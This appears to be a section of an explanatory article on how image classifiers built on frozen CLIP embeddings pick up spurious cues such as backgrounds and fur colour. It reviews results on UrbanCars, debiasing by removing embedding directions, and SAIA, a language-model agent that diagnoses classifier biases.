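Developers often freeze CLIP's image network and train a small classifier on its embeddings. If a cue has a large effect on the embeddings, the classifier can easily learn to rely on it. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, from October 2026, measures this effect on UrbanCars, a dataset of city and country car pictures with a misleading background and a misleading second object.

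The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Two pictures with the same type of car and the same type of background had an average similarity of 0.630. The average was 0.589 when only the type of background differed and 0.584 when only the type of car differed. Changing the background reduced the similarity by 0.041, almost as much as the 0.046 from changing the car.

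The effect is stronger among the pictures that a classifier is most likely to confuse. Because each cue usually matches the car, two random training pictures of different car types share at least one cue only 18.1% of the time. Among the 986 most similar of the 16 million such pairs, 94.8% shared at least one cue and 47.6% shared both.

A linear classifier trained on the frozen embeddings scored 81.18% overall but 38.71% on the worst of the eight combinations of car, background and object. Matching pictures to written descriptions scored 50.00% overall, the same as guessing, and 0% on the worst combination. That combination seems to contain only 62 test pictures, judging by the percentages, so small differences between methods on it mean little.

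Some debiasing methods ask a language model to name the likely cues, then remove the corresponding directions from the embeddings. On UrbanCars, one such method, PRISM, lowered the accuracy on the worst combination from 38.71% to 3.23%. When the researchers gave it the true cues, the accuracy was still only 17.74%. They think the directions overlap too much, since those for background and the second object have a similarity of 0.58. Removing one leaves part of the other behind, and the classifier relies on what is left.

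Their own method does not require the cues to be named. It learns a transformation that pushes apart very similar pictures with different labels, assuming that a shared cue makes them similar. They report 81.18% on the worst combination, against 61.29% for the best competing method. They also give 81.18% as the overall accuracy of the untreated classifier, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

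Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, studied the side effects of removing a cue from frozen embeddings. Their datasets include Waterbirds and CounterAnimal, a collection of animal photographs sorted by whether the background is usual for the animal, such as a polar bear on snow or on grass. For each cue they estimate a direction v of length 1, normally from 500 pictures with the cue and 500 without it. They then subtract that direction from the embedding h:

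new h = h − (v · h) v

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the new embedding is (0, 4), which contains nothing along v.

Ideally, removing a cue would leave the answers unchanged for pictures that never had it. Zaigrajew and colleagues call any loss of accuracy on those pictures *collateral damage*. A linear support vector machine, a standard way to find a boundary between two groups, was best at separating pictures with a cue from those without it, but removing the direction it found still caused collateral damage. Methods based on sparse autoencoders, which break embeddings into many narrower features, often caused less.

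The same problem could arise with fur. If the direction for dark fur in a model's embeddings overlaps with the one for cats, removing the fur direction would also remove some information about the species.

### Searching for a preference nobody has named

Penzel and Denzler's recolouring test works only if someone already suspects fur colour. They applied two existing methods to the networks they had trained on cats and dogs to see whether an automatic search would have found fur colour. The methods search for directions in a network's features that matter for its answers, then use CLIP to label them in words.

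For the network trained on all colours, the most important direction behind "cat" was described by words such as "cats" and "lynx". For the network trained on dark cats and light dogs, the words were "vehicles", "automobiles" and "wagon", while "black" appeared for the second direction and "darkness" for the third. These words hint at the bias, but the researchers concluded that the bias would be hard to discover from the example pictures alone without knowing how they had trained the network.

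Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, instead used a language model agent, SAIA, to investigate the classifier. (They are not the Li and colleagues who built UrbanCars.) SAIA can write and run code, generate and edit pictures, and find the real photographs that score highest. Its instructions include the example of a dog classifier that gives white dogs higher scores.

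The agent first proposes possible preferences and tests them. To check for a preference for white dogs, it could generate a picture of a brown dog, have an editor turn the fur white and compare the classifier's scores. Once it settles on an explanation, it has to pass a check:

1. Another copy of the language model writes ten descriptions of pictures that should get high scores if the explanation is right, and ten that should get low scores.
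2. An image generator produces the pictures, and the classifier scores them.
3. If the two groups don't differ enough, the agent studies the exceptions and starts a new round of tests.

The agent has up to ten rounds but usually stopped after two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3.

Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 artificial classifiers with known preferences. Each combines an object detector with a rule that lowers the score if a certain attribute is missing. The 25 classifiers with a colour preference cover buses, umbrellas, ties, kites and frisbees in five colours, but no animals. The agent's explanations predicted the classifiers' scores more accurately with each round, and more accurately than the explanations of an agent without the check. They were less accurate for classifiers whose preferences run against stereotypes, such as a tie detector that prefers ties on women.

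The clearest success rates come from ten more classifiers with two preferences each. The agent identified both attributes in four of the five classifiers that gave a high score only if both were present, for instance a wooden bench on a beach. It found both in only one of the five that gave a high score if either was present. An agent without the check never found both. The researchers think the agent tends to stop searching once it has found one attribute that explains the scores.

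This matters for the cat and dog images, where a network might call an animal a dog because it is bright or because it is on grass. An agent that stopped after finding the brightness cue would miss the grass. The success rates are rough because they come from five classifiers of each kind. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and a newer one might search more thoroughly.

The artificial classifiers are probably easier to diagnose than trained networks, because a rule with a single named attribute lowers their scores. The agent also examined two real models. It reported that CLIP scores teachers higher in classrooms, and that YOLOv8, a detector used here for driving scenes, scores pedestrians higher at crosswalks. Li and colleagues checked both findings on real photographs. The average pedestrian score was 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one. The average teacher score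 was 0.25 with a classroom and 0.23 without, so the classroom effect looked weaker than in the agent's own tests on generated pictures, where the scores were 0.22 and 0.17.
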